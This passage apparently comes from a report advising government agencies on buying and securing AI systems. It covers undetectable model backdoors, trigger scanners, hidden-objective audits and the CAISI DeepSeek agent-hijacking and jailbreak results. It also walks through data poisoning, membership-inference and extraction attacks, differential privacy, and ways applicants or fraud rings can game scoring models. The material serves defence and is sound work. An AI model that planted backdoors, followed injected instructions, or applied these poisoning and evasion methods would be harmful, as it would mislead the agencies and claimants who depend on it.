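A buyer who can read the weights might notice the signature check. The other result applies even to that buyer, but only for certain simple kinds of model. Training these models begins with drawing random numbers. A dishonest trainer can draw numbers that contain a secret pattern and then train the model normally. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the model's answer with a slight change to the input. For models that use a method called random Fourier features, even a buyer with all the weights and the training data would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable to distinguish a tampered model from one trained honestly.

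The theorem rules out a general inspection method that could certify any model as clean. It does not show that anyone has put such a backdoor in a government system, or that one could be hidden this well in the weights of a large language model. An official can accept a supplier's clean scan only as evidence that the scanner found nothing.

Real attackers may hide their triggers less carefully, and detection has improved. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner for language models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tries pieces of those fragments as triggers and checks for characteristic changes in the model's outputs and internal activity. It recovered working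 triggers from a range of models. However, the scanner needs access to the model's internals, so an agency could not run it on a typical hosted model. Its success against known kinds of backdoor also doesn't show how well it would detect one designed to evade it.

Access to the model made a large difference in another experiment. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result supports paying for inspection rights where a vendor will sell them, although four teams are very few and a hidden aim differs from a backdoor with a trigger.

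An agency can also depend less on detection. A score that is a plain sum of twenty weighted facts cannot contain the employer-and-rent trigger, which needs a more complicated model, and an auditor can read every weight in an afternoon. The agency therefore has good reason to prefer the simple model when the complicated one is only slightly more accurate. If a contractor trains the model, the agency can ask for the code and data and repeat the training itself. The agency should supply the random numbers, because that is where the trainer in the theorem hides the secret. Repeating the training does not protect against tampered data, which the next section covers.

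### What the DeepSeek evaluation can tell a buyer

Published evaluations can help an agency choose between models before it spends money on its own tests. The best-known government example is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests commercial models. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises results from 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

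The most useful result for a buyer concerns agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against an agent. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on the US frontier models tested. In the simulated setting, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model stops refusing them. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

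NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 60 per cent against 5 per cent, and an agency might accept an agent that follows 1 per cent of hidden instructions but not one that follows 5 per cent. The summary also gives no separate hijacking figure for gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that would be the natural alternative for an agency that wants to run its own model.

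The announcement also invited suspicion because the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, declared in it that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Eric Hartford, who publishes modified open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation was political and contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. The hijacking test measured how easily a third party can misdirect the model, which matters to a buyer whatever the developer intended. Hartford is right that it did not look for a backdoor. The politics are a reason for other laboratories to repeat the test, but they don't account for a difference that large.

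The figures are also getting old. A later NIST post on hijacking repeats the finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable, but it relies on the same evaluation. CAISI has since tested DeepSeek V4, and NIST puts the US lead in capability at roughly eight months. An agency can't infer from this gap how often V4 would follow a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter.

An agency could run a version of the hijacking test itself. In earlier work, CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. According to NIST, it gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. A benefits agency could add a fifth setting with a dummy mailbox and a dummy case database. Officials told GAO that well-defined tests that work for every AI system do not yet exist, so a published score is better for drawing up a shortlist than for making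 the final choice.

Other governments are also examining models before they buy them. Japan's Digital Agency is testing three domestically developed language models on its government cloud, and Sekiguchi (2026) reports that checks on a model's development history and the legality of its training data are becoming part of procurement.

### What went wrong in earlier purchases

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common any problem is, but in several the contract lacked a term the agency needed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was short of time when it bought a system that drafts disaster plans for local communities, so it used an existing contract, which did not let it require further testing from the vendor after the award. For another system, which estimated storm damage from aerial photographs, FEMA had not obtained the rights it needed to share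 the results with state and federal partners. Homeland Security has since retired both systems.

Maven looks for possible targets in satellite and aerial images. The Defense Department first paid for it without clear written requirements, and Maven's managers then found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They have been adding performance measures to later contracts and now test several vendors' products under small contracts before committing to a large one. At the VA, the team behind a system for assessing benefit claims found the department's standard security language inadequate and began writing its own.

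GSA got a chatbot because a vendor offered it as an extra in software for tracking building maintenance. The agency had not asked for the chatbot and so had set no requirements or terms for it.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, addresses most of these failures. According to GAO, it tells agencies to settle data rights, privacy and vendor lock-in (dependence on one supplier) in the contract, and to obtain an authorization to operate (ATO) before deployment. It also encourages them to test products before awarding a contract. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data the system will process in use. If a vendor has seen the test claims, it can tune the fraud score to them, and the agency would then learn little from a good result.

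OMB also wants agencies to share lessons and useful clauses through a GSA website. GAO found that none of the four agencies collected such lessons systematically, and all four agreed to start. Until they do, each buyer has to work out for itself which terms it needs.

### Terms to put in the contract

GSA has now written many of those terms for language models. Its clause, Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, so it remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

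The clause applies to GSA procurements in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. The fraud score is not a language model, so its buyers have to write equivalent terms themselves. The clause also does not apply when the language model is incidental to the product, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This exemption might cover GSA's maintenance chatbot.

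The table's middle column draws on Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and FedScoop. The right-hand column lists what a careful buyer could add.

| Subject | GSA clause | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Training on agency data | Forbidden unless the contract expressly allows it | The same ban for predictive models |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model; 7 days to report a change that weakens safeguards or performance | The old version stays available until the agency has tested the new one |
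| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates; evidence kept for 90 days | Longer retention where appeals take longer |
| Test access | The government may run automated assessments and suspend use at any time | Permission for people to attack a test copy |
| Logs | A summary of the model's recorded steps, available to the agency's own software | Full inputs and outputs, with the model version |
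| Components | Disclosure of changes made for a foreign government | A list of models, datasets and libraries, with versions and hashes |
| Exit | Export in open formats; deletion of data, fine-tuned weights and backups | A trial export before each renewal |

The list of components matters most when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library or model. An official can then search the list for the affected version in minutes, instead of having to write to every vendor and wait for replies.

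Vendors persuaded GSA to narrow the clause. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had called the duties in the June draft unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Under the final version, a contractor must pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that incident reports now need to cover only events that may affect that data, and that reports filed under FedRAMP can count if the contracting officer receives them at the same time.

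The vendors had a point, since a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot notify users it doesn't know about. But this means the developer will usually have no obligation to the agency. If researchers find a backdoor in an open-weight model, the agency will learn of it in time only when someone on its staff or at its contractor is watching for such news.

### When the vendor changes the model

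Suppose the benefits agency tests its new assistant with 200 letters that contain hidden instructions. The assistant obeys the instructions in four, an attack success rate of 2 per cent, and an official accepts the risk. Three months later the vendor installs a newer model without any action by the agency, and the product name and screen stay the same. The 2 per cent rate was measured on the old model, and the new one might obey the instructions in one letter or in forty.

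Models have changed this much before. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other whole numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Those models are now obsolete and caseworkers rarely need to identify prime numbers, but anyone relying on the March result would have overestimated the June version's accuracy. Updates can also make a model safer, but the agency cannot tell what effect an update has had until it tests the model again.

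GSA's notice periods help but leave some gaps. A vendor must give 30 days' notice if it replaces the model, but it may not consider a small adjustment a material change that requires notice. It has seven days to report a change that weakens safeguards, but it may not notice the weakening. Many vendors build their products on another company's model, and that company may be slow to tell them about changes. If that company withdraws a model, the vendor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

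An agency should keep its 200 test letters, hide them from the vendor, and send them again after each announced change and about once a month to catch unannounced ones. GSA does something similar on USAi, its platform for chat tools, where it runs the same performance tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. A contract can also fix the model version and require the vendor to record it with every answer.

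If the new version fails, the agency needs an alternative. It may also have to switch for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. GSA added Anthropic's Claude to its main purchasing schedule in August 2025, and by the following spring Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) was describing the government's "very public breakup" with the company. Price can also force a switch. The Army was able to reject a proposal for targeting software, with licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, because it did not yet depend on the product. An agency whose caseworkers have used one assistant for three years is in a weaker position, unless it has already tried exporting its data and running its test letters on a competitor's model.

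## Protecting the data a model learns from and can reveal

An attacker who writes some of a model's training records can corrupt the model, even if the agency using it checks every model file it loads. A trained model can also reveal facts about the people in those records. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The advice is not binding, but CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies to review it.

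### How outsiders get data into a model

Language models learn mostly from public web pages. Some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever trains a model downloads the current version of each page. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change its pages. NSA estimates that buying enough domains to poison such a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Attackers can also exploit Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month at known times, by timing an edit so that the snapshot captures it before a volunteer removes it. Few agencies train on web data themselves, but most buy models trained on it.

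Attackers can influence an agency's own models more directly through the forms citizens submit, as when a fraud ring files honest-looking claims before the yearly retraining.

If an agency retrains a public chatbot on answers that users marked as helpful, a group of users can also teach it a wrong answer by marking that answer as helpful. NSA wants agencies to hold user feedback to the same security standards as any other training data.

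An attacker can also corrupt an assistant without touching its training. Many assistants search a folder of documents for relevant passages and base their answers on what they find. If someone changes the income limit on a page in that folder, the next caseworker who asks about the limit gets the wrong figure. The attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining, and the model stays exactly as the agency tested it. Documents can also carry hidden instructions, which a later section covers.

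### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens (word fragments), the attacker would have to write roughly 155,000 documents and get them all into the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs that many. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic.

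Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

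The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

A simpler model shows how the number of planted records can matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose a fraud model gives each employer its own weight. Twenty past claims name one employer, and six of them were fraudulent, a rate of 30 per cent. A ring then files 280 small, clean claims that name the same employer, and the rate falls to 2 per cent. The rate falls by the same amount whether the agency holds a hundred thousand claims that name other employers or ten million, because those claims contain no information about this one. Language models are far more complicated, but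 a rare trigger phrase is similar because almost no clean text mentions it.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. This is the kind of language-model training an agency is most likely to do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

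The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and an attack that made an assistant recommend approval for certain claims might need more documents. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The result therefore does not show that an agency is safe with fewer than 250 poisoned documents, or that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way.

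It does weaken one piece of the allied advice, which came out five months earlier. NSA suggests adding clean data during training to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are few of them, but in the fine-tuning experiment, a hundredfold increase in clean data barely helped. There is better evidence for training on clean data after the poisoning, which gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But an agency that does not know it has been attacked cannot tell when it has done enough of this training, so it is safer to keep poisoned records out.

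### Keeping bad records out

Most of the defences are record-keeping, and an agency can apply them to the fraud score's yearly retraining without any research skills.

Protecting the data starts with provenance, a record of where each claim came from, when it arrived and who judged it honest or fraudulent. The NSA recommends a signed ledger where staff can add entries but nobody can remove them. Anyone who corrects a record signs the change, and the old version stays. If investigators uncover a fraud ring two years later, the agency can then find every claim the ring filed and every model trained on those claims.

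When the dataset is complete, the agency calculates its hash, the same kind of fingerprint it uses for model files, and calculates it again just before training. NSA advises stopping the training run and auditing the database if a check of this kind fails. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the data since the first calculation, so the check cannot detect a dishonest claim that was in the dataset from the start.

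Only a few named people should have write access to the training data. A clerk who corrects a misspelt address needs to change the live claim but has no reason to change the training copy. The folder of documents an assistant searches needs the same care, but many offices let all their staff edit it. The agency can let anyone propose a change and have the policy's owner approve it before the assistant can search the new text.

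Holding new data back gives the agency time to discover fraud. If claims wait a year before they enter the training set, disputes, tip-offs and checks against tax records may expose some of the ring's claims first. NSA similarly advises those who collect web data to freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. But the delay also means the model learns about new kinds of fraud a year late. An agency could shorten the wait for claims that an investigator has examined and keep the full year for those it paid without dispute.

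The agency also needs a sample of claims it has good reason to trust. It can pick 1,000 claims at random each year, regardless of their scores, and have investigators check them fully. It then compares a newly trained candidate model with the current one on those claims. A large drop in accuracy is a warning, but the test can miss a small attack. If the ring filed 280 of the year's 100,000 claims, the sample would contain about three of them, and investigators might find nothing wrong with any.

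A more sensitive check is to score the whole year's claims with both models and list the groups whose scores fell most. The employer in the example, whose apparent fraud rate dropped from 30 per cent to 2, would be near the top of the list. Somebody then has to find out why 280 people suddenly started naming it.

NSA also recommends software that removes statistically unusual records before training. This should catch crude attacks, but a careful ring makes its claims look ordinary. An agency should also be wary of the allied rule of thumb that slow changes in the data suggest natural drift and sudden ones suggest an attack, because a ring that files five or six claims a week for a year would look like drift.

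### How a model reveals whose records it learned from

In the strongest form of membership inference, the attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data and trains many reference models, about half of them with the record in question and half without it. The attacker measures how well each reference model predicts the record, then queries the target model and judges which group its prediction resembles.

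In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well an attacker can tell whether a record was used in the first stage of a language model's training. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random member of the training set a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Under typical training conditions, the attack stayed below 0.7. For one small model, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it. An agency can therefore reduce the risk by removing duplicate records and making fewer passes over the data.

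Fine-tuned models leak much more, because they are usually trained on a small dataset several times over. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to train reference models. The attacker gets the probability of each token in a text from both the fine-tuned model and the public model it came from. Looking only at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, the attacker calculates how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token, and adds up the increases and decreases separately. If the increases outweigh the decreases by enough, the attacker concludes that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

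The table gives their results on news articles, with the attack set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of texts that were not in the training data. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The figures in brackets, calculated from their results, show how confident an attacker should be after a positive result if he initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the text was in the training data.

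| Model | Members found after full fine-tuning | Members found after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% (45%) | 1.5% (1.5%) |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% (50%) | 7.7% (7%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% (50%) | 17.6% (15%) |

Even the best attack is wrong about half the time when the attacker starts with very little information, but attackers rarely start with so little. An attacker who already thinks there is an even chance that his neighbour was investigated becomes almost certain after a positive result from a fully fine-tuned model.

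The attacker needs the model's token probabilities and a suitable model for comparison. Many chat products hide the probabilities, so a contractor with direct access to the model is a more likely attacker than a member of the public. The comparison model is easier to get when an agency fine-tunes an open-weight model, because anyone can download the original. Having a comparison model matters a good deal. A separate attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.826, while methods without a comparison model reached only about 0.6.

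Predictive models can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports an AUC of 0.71 for such an attack on a deliberately vulnerable classifier of cancer doctors' notes. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* lists defences that include rounding the model's scores and limiting how closely it fits its training data. The fraud score has only twenty weights, fitted to many thousands of claims, so it has little capacity to memorise any one person's data.

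### Getting the text itself out

Training-data extraction recovers the content of a training record. In the standard test, the tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. An agency can run this test on its own model because it has the training data. An outsider has to guess the opening words, which is easier when the records are standard letters or forms.

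In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in 2025. Most attempts yielded 10 per cent of a book or less, but one model reproduced nearly all of a famous novel. This shows that a vendor's safeguards do not reliably prevent extraction. It is weaker evidence that a model would reveal a claimant's letter, because copies or excerpts of a famous novel probably appear many times on the web.

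Hospital records are closer to what agencies hold. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task that does not involve repeating names. They then gave each model the text just before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the first letter, and asked it to continue. A small model with one billion parameters completed 91 names correctly after fine-tuning. It had completed 25 before fine-tuning, presumably because many names are common and the first letter helps. It got 15 different names right both times. An 8-billion-parameter model's correct completions fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

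An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned model would have attributed all 91 names to the hospital's data. Testing the original model as well avoids this mistake. The study doesn't show that fine-tuning on such records is safe, since several of the other models revealed more names after fine-tuning, and the team regards its results as roughly a lower limit on what an attacker could extract.

An agency also cannot assume that a record is safe because it appears only once. In the same study, how often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of health applications, reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a good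 result on one does not show that a model resists the other, and an agency has to test for both.

### What differential privacy guarantees

These tests show only how well known attacks work. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against any attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. M is a training method that involves some randomness, and S is any set of models it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

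P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

One person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A lower ε means stronger privacy. In practice, the training program limits how far any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise to each adjustment.

Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attacker initially believes there is a 1 per cent chance that a woman's record is in the data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Whatever he sees in the model is at most e ≈ 2.718 times as likely if her record is in the data as if it isn't, so his odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99. That is a probability of 2.718/101.718, or about 2.7 per cent. The guarantee holds even if he knows every other record in the dataset.

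| ε | Most that a 1% belief can become | Most that a 50% belief can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.97% |

The label "differentially private" therefore means little until the vendor gives the value of ε. At ε = 8, the top of the range that Szep and colleagues used, the guarantee would still allow an attacker to become almost certain that a particular record was in the training data. Real attacks usually achieve less than this worst case, but the agency would again have to rely on tests, rather than the guarantee, to show that.

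An official should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers a single claim and the woman filed three, the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of up to e³, and his belief can rise from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The size of δ also matters, because with a million records, δ = 0.00001 would permit a method that publishes about ten of them at random.

The noise that protects individuals also reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. Suppose an agency publishes the number of fraudulent claims in each occupation, with enough noise for ε = 1. The usual method adds a typical error of about 1.4 claims to each count, whatever the size of the group. In an occupation with 10,000 claims, this changes the fraud rate by about 0.01 percentage points. In one with 20 claims, it changes the rate by about 7 points, which could make an honest group look fraudulent. Training a model is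 more complicated, but the same problem arises. Noise that hides one person also hides much of what a small group has in common, so a fraud score trained this way may treat unusual claimants worse than typical ones.

Differential privacy also has drawbacks for language models. On the discharge summaries, it reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60 per cent, the best result of the four defences the team compared, but training was unstable and the results varied from run to run. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, which its developers acknowledge is still less useful than comparable models trained without it. They also warn that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. An agency that privately fine-tunes an ordinary model therefore does not protect the people whose data the developer used to train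 it.

Federal policy offers little help in choosing between privacy and accuracy. In March 2026 GAO compared OMB's guidance with the views of 12 experts, who had named ten privacy risks from AI, such as re-identifying anonymous records. The guidance did not specify which kinds of privacy risk agencies should consider. It fully addressed two of the ten challenges that OMB could reasonably address (staff skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place) and partly addressed the other eight. It named no tools for differential privacy. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of the risks and provide more guidance or information-sharing on the eight challenges. OMB did not comment, and GAO still listed both recommendations as open in April. Until OMB acts on them, each agency has to choose and justify its own ε.

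### Why removing names or deleting records falls short

Many agencies strip names and identity numbers from records before training. This is worth doing because a model can't reveal a name that wasn't in its training data, but other details can identify a person just as well. In a town of 20,000 people, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, about half the residents have a date of birth that nobody else in town shares. About 70 per cent have a unique combination of birth date and sex. Anyone with a list of residents' names and these details could put names back on those records.

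Attackers do not need exact information to identify people in a dataset. *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* cites work in which people were re-identified from imprecise background knowledge, even though the publisher had deliberately altered the data. Free text is even harder to clean. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* warns that a model trained on de-identified medical reports may memorise medication names, device identifiers and patterns of context that outsiders can match with other data. Similarly, a caseworker's note about "the widow whose bakery burned down" would identify her to people in her town even though it doesn't name her.

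Deleting a record from the database later has a similar weakness, because it doesn't change the model's weights, which training adjusted to fit all the records together. The sure way to remove the record's influence is to retrain the model without it. Retraining takes minutes for the fraud score, so the agency can leave out deleted records at every scheduled retraining, but it can be very expensive for a large language model.

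Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, called machine unlearning, which train a finished model to stop producing chosen information. Szep and colleagues found one of these methods more consistent than differential privacy, but it depended on having a good list of the information to remove. Machine unlearning reduces leakage in tests, but it doesn't guarantee that none of the information remains. Before promising a citizen that her data is gone, an official should check the provenance ledger to see which models were trained on it.

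### When to leave sensitive records out of training

A language model cannot limit what it learned from particular training records to particular users. If an agency fine-tunes an assistant on all its case files, a clerk who may open only housing cases can query a model that has also learned from child-protection cases. NSA's general rule is to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input data. OMB's M-25-21 tells agencies not to assume that a model poses the same privacy risk as the data behind it, since the risk varies between models. An agency can follow both by giving the model the same sensitivity level as its data until tests justify a different one.

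Often a model can do its task without being trained on real records. An assistant that drafts letters has to learn the agency's tone and rules, and it can learn both from a few hundred letters about fictional claimants. If it also needs facts about a real claimant, it can look them up when a caseworker asks. The database then checks whether that caseworker may see the file, and deleting the file removes it from future answers. Prompt injection could make the assistant reveal records it looks up, but the agency can limit which files it may open.

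The fraud score, however, has to learn from real claims, because fictional ones would reflect only what the staff already believe about fraud. The agency should therefore leave out details that add little accuracy, use a simple model and show users no more of the score than they need. Sensitive records are hardest to justify in a model that many outsiders will query or that the agency plans to publish, because the agency can't recall every copy once somebody has downloaded the model.

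### Records that staff paste into chatbots

None of these measures would have prevented the best-documented recent leak from a public agency. The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia runs a program that responds to the 2022 floods by buying back, rebuilding or raising flood-prone homes. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary staff member uploaded a spreadsheet about the program's applicants to ChatGPT, which the authority had not approved for this use. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows.

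The authority announced the breach nearly seven months later, on a public holiday in October. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reported an initial estimate of up to 3,000 people affected. Forensic analysis later put the number at 2,031, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no bank details, passport numbers or tax file numbers. The authority has found no evidence that a third party obtained it.

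The records left the agency's control when the employee uploaded them, whether or not any model later learned from them. Nobody attacked a model, and neither differential privacy nor a training-data ledger would have made a difference. The authority has responded with conventional measures. It now limits manual downloads from its main systems and blocks uploads of personal information to AI tools, and it has given staff more training. The download limit may be the most useful of these, because an employee without the spreadsheet cannot paste it anywhere, even from a personal phone that the agency's filters do not cover.

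Blocking alone leaves the employee with 12,000 rows to sort and no tool for the job. Providing an approved assistant, under a contract that forbids the vendor from training on agency data and requires it to delete that data, removes some of the temptation to use an unapproved one. Staff can still give the assistant far more data than the task requires, so the agency has to decide which kinds of records they may enter and make the rule short enough for a temporary worker to learn on the first day.

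## Hardening predictive models against manipulated inputs

An agency can guard its training data well and still get wrong answers, because the people its model assesses often choose the model's inputs. Evasion takes different forms in different systems. A claimant adjusts facts on a form to lower a fraud score, and a taxpayer might split one large deduction into several ordinary-looking ones so that an audit-selection model does not select the return. Someone who wants another person's benefits submits a forged licence to a document checker and uses a mask or a doctored video to fool a face matcher.

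The malware detectors that agencies buy are often predictive models too. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report from the research organisation MITRE, describes how researchers got past a detector from the company Cylance by adding strings of text to malicious programs. The programs ran as before, but the detector no longer caught them. Users of the blogging site Tumblr defeated its filter for adult pictures by adding innocuous content to their posts. The experiments with the 3D-printed turtle and with stickers on a stop sign both date from 2017. The models they tested are long obsolete, so the results are poor evidence about current models.

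### What an attacker can learn about the model

An attacker who knows a model's weights can calculate how best to alter an input to fool it without contacting the agency. The attacker could be an employee of the contractor that trained the fraud-scoring model, or anyone if the agency runs an open-weight model.

An attacker who can only query the model has to change one fact at a time and watch the output. Near a fraud score of 0.8, adding 0.1 to a fact with a weight of 0.3 changes the score by only about 0.005, so the attacker may not see the effect if the screen shows too few decimal places.

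Other attackers see only the agency's letters and the outcomes of appeals. Suppose the agency writes that it held a payment because the bank account was too new, and the cut-off could be anywhere in the first sixteen months. A claimant who halves the range each time needs four claims to find the cut-off to within a month, which takes nearly half a year if each decision takes six weeks. But a fraud ring with sixteen stolen identities can file sixteen claims at once, with accounts of different ages, and find the cut-off from the first batch of letters. Limiting claims per person therefore does little against a ring. Limiting claims per device, phone number and bank account works better, though it can also block claims from families who share a phone.

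### How far an applicant can move a linear score

For a simple score, there is an exact formula for the worst that an applicant can do. Write the total as w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the facts x multiplied by their weights w, and b is a constant. If the applicant changes the facts by amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the total changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

If no fact can change by more than ε in either direction, each fact can change the score by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the score can change by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) in total. To lower the score by this much, the applicant reduces every fact that has a positive weight by ε and increases every fact that has a negative weight by ε.

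Suppose a score is the weighted sum of three facts, measured on a common scale. The weights are 0.8 for the gap between declared income and the usual pay for the job, −0.5 for the age of the bank account, and 0.3 for the number of other claims at the address. If an applicant can change each fact by up to ε = 0.5, they can move the total by up to 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.8.

The agency's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Suppose a fraudulent claim starts with a total of 1.9 and a score of 0.87, like the earlier one. The table shows how far the applicant can lower that score as the agency replaces the applicant's statements with data from other sources.

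| Facts the applicant can still change | Largest drop in total | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | 0.75 | Agency pays |
| Account age and address, once income comes from employers' payroll reports | 0.40 | 0.82 | Investigator |
| Account age, once property records also confirm the address | 0.25 | 0.84 | Investigator |

The agency has not changed any of the model's weights, but this applicant can no longer get the claim through. Verified data helps most when it replaces whichever fact has the largest absolute weight among those the applicant can alter.

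Checking inputs against outside records can catch false claims, but it does not catch facts that a fraud ring has arranged in advance. For example, if the ring opens bank accounts a year early, the bank will truthfully confirm their age. Payroll reports are harder to arrange because the ring would have to set up a false employer that files returns. Identity data can also come from a third party. *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the sign-in service for federal websites now accepts mobile driver's licences. The issuing state digitally signs the data, so altering a birth date invalidates the signature. Because outside records can be late or wrong, claimants need a quick way to correct them.

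The formula also depends on ε, which investigators have to estimate from what they know of real fraud. An applicant who can change a fact by more than they expect can exceed the limit.

Designers can restrict the sign of a feature's weight if people can add that feature but not remove it. If a malware detector gives every piece of a program's content a weight of zero or more, adding harmless text cannot make a malicious program look safer. The detector loses some accuracy because it can no longer treat any content as evidence that a program is safe.

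### What changes in a deep network

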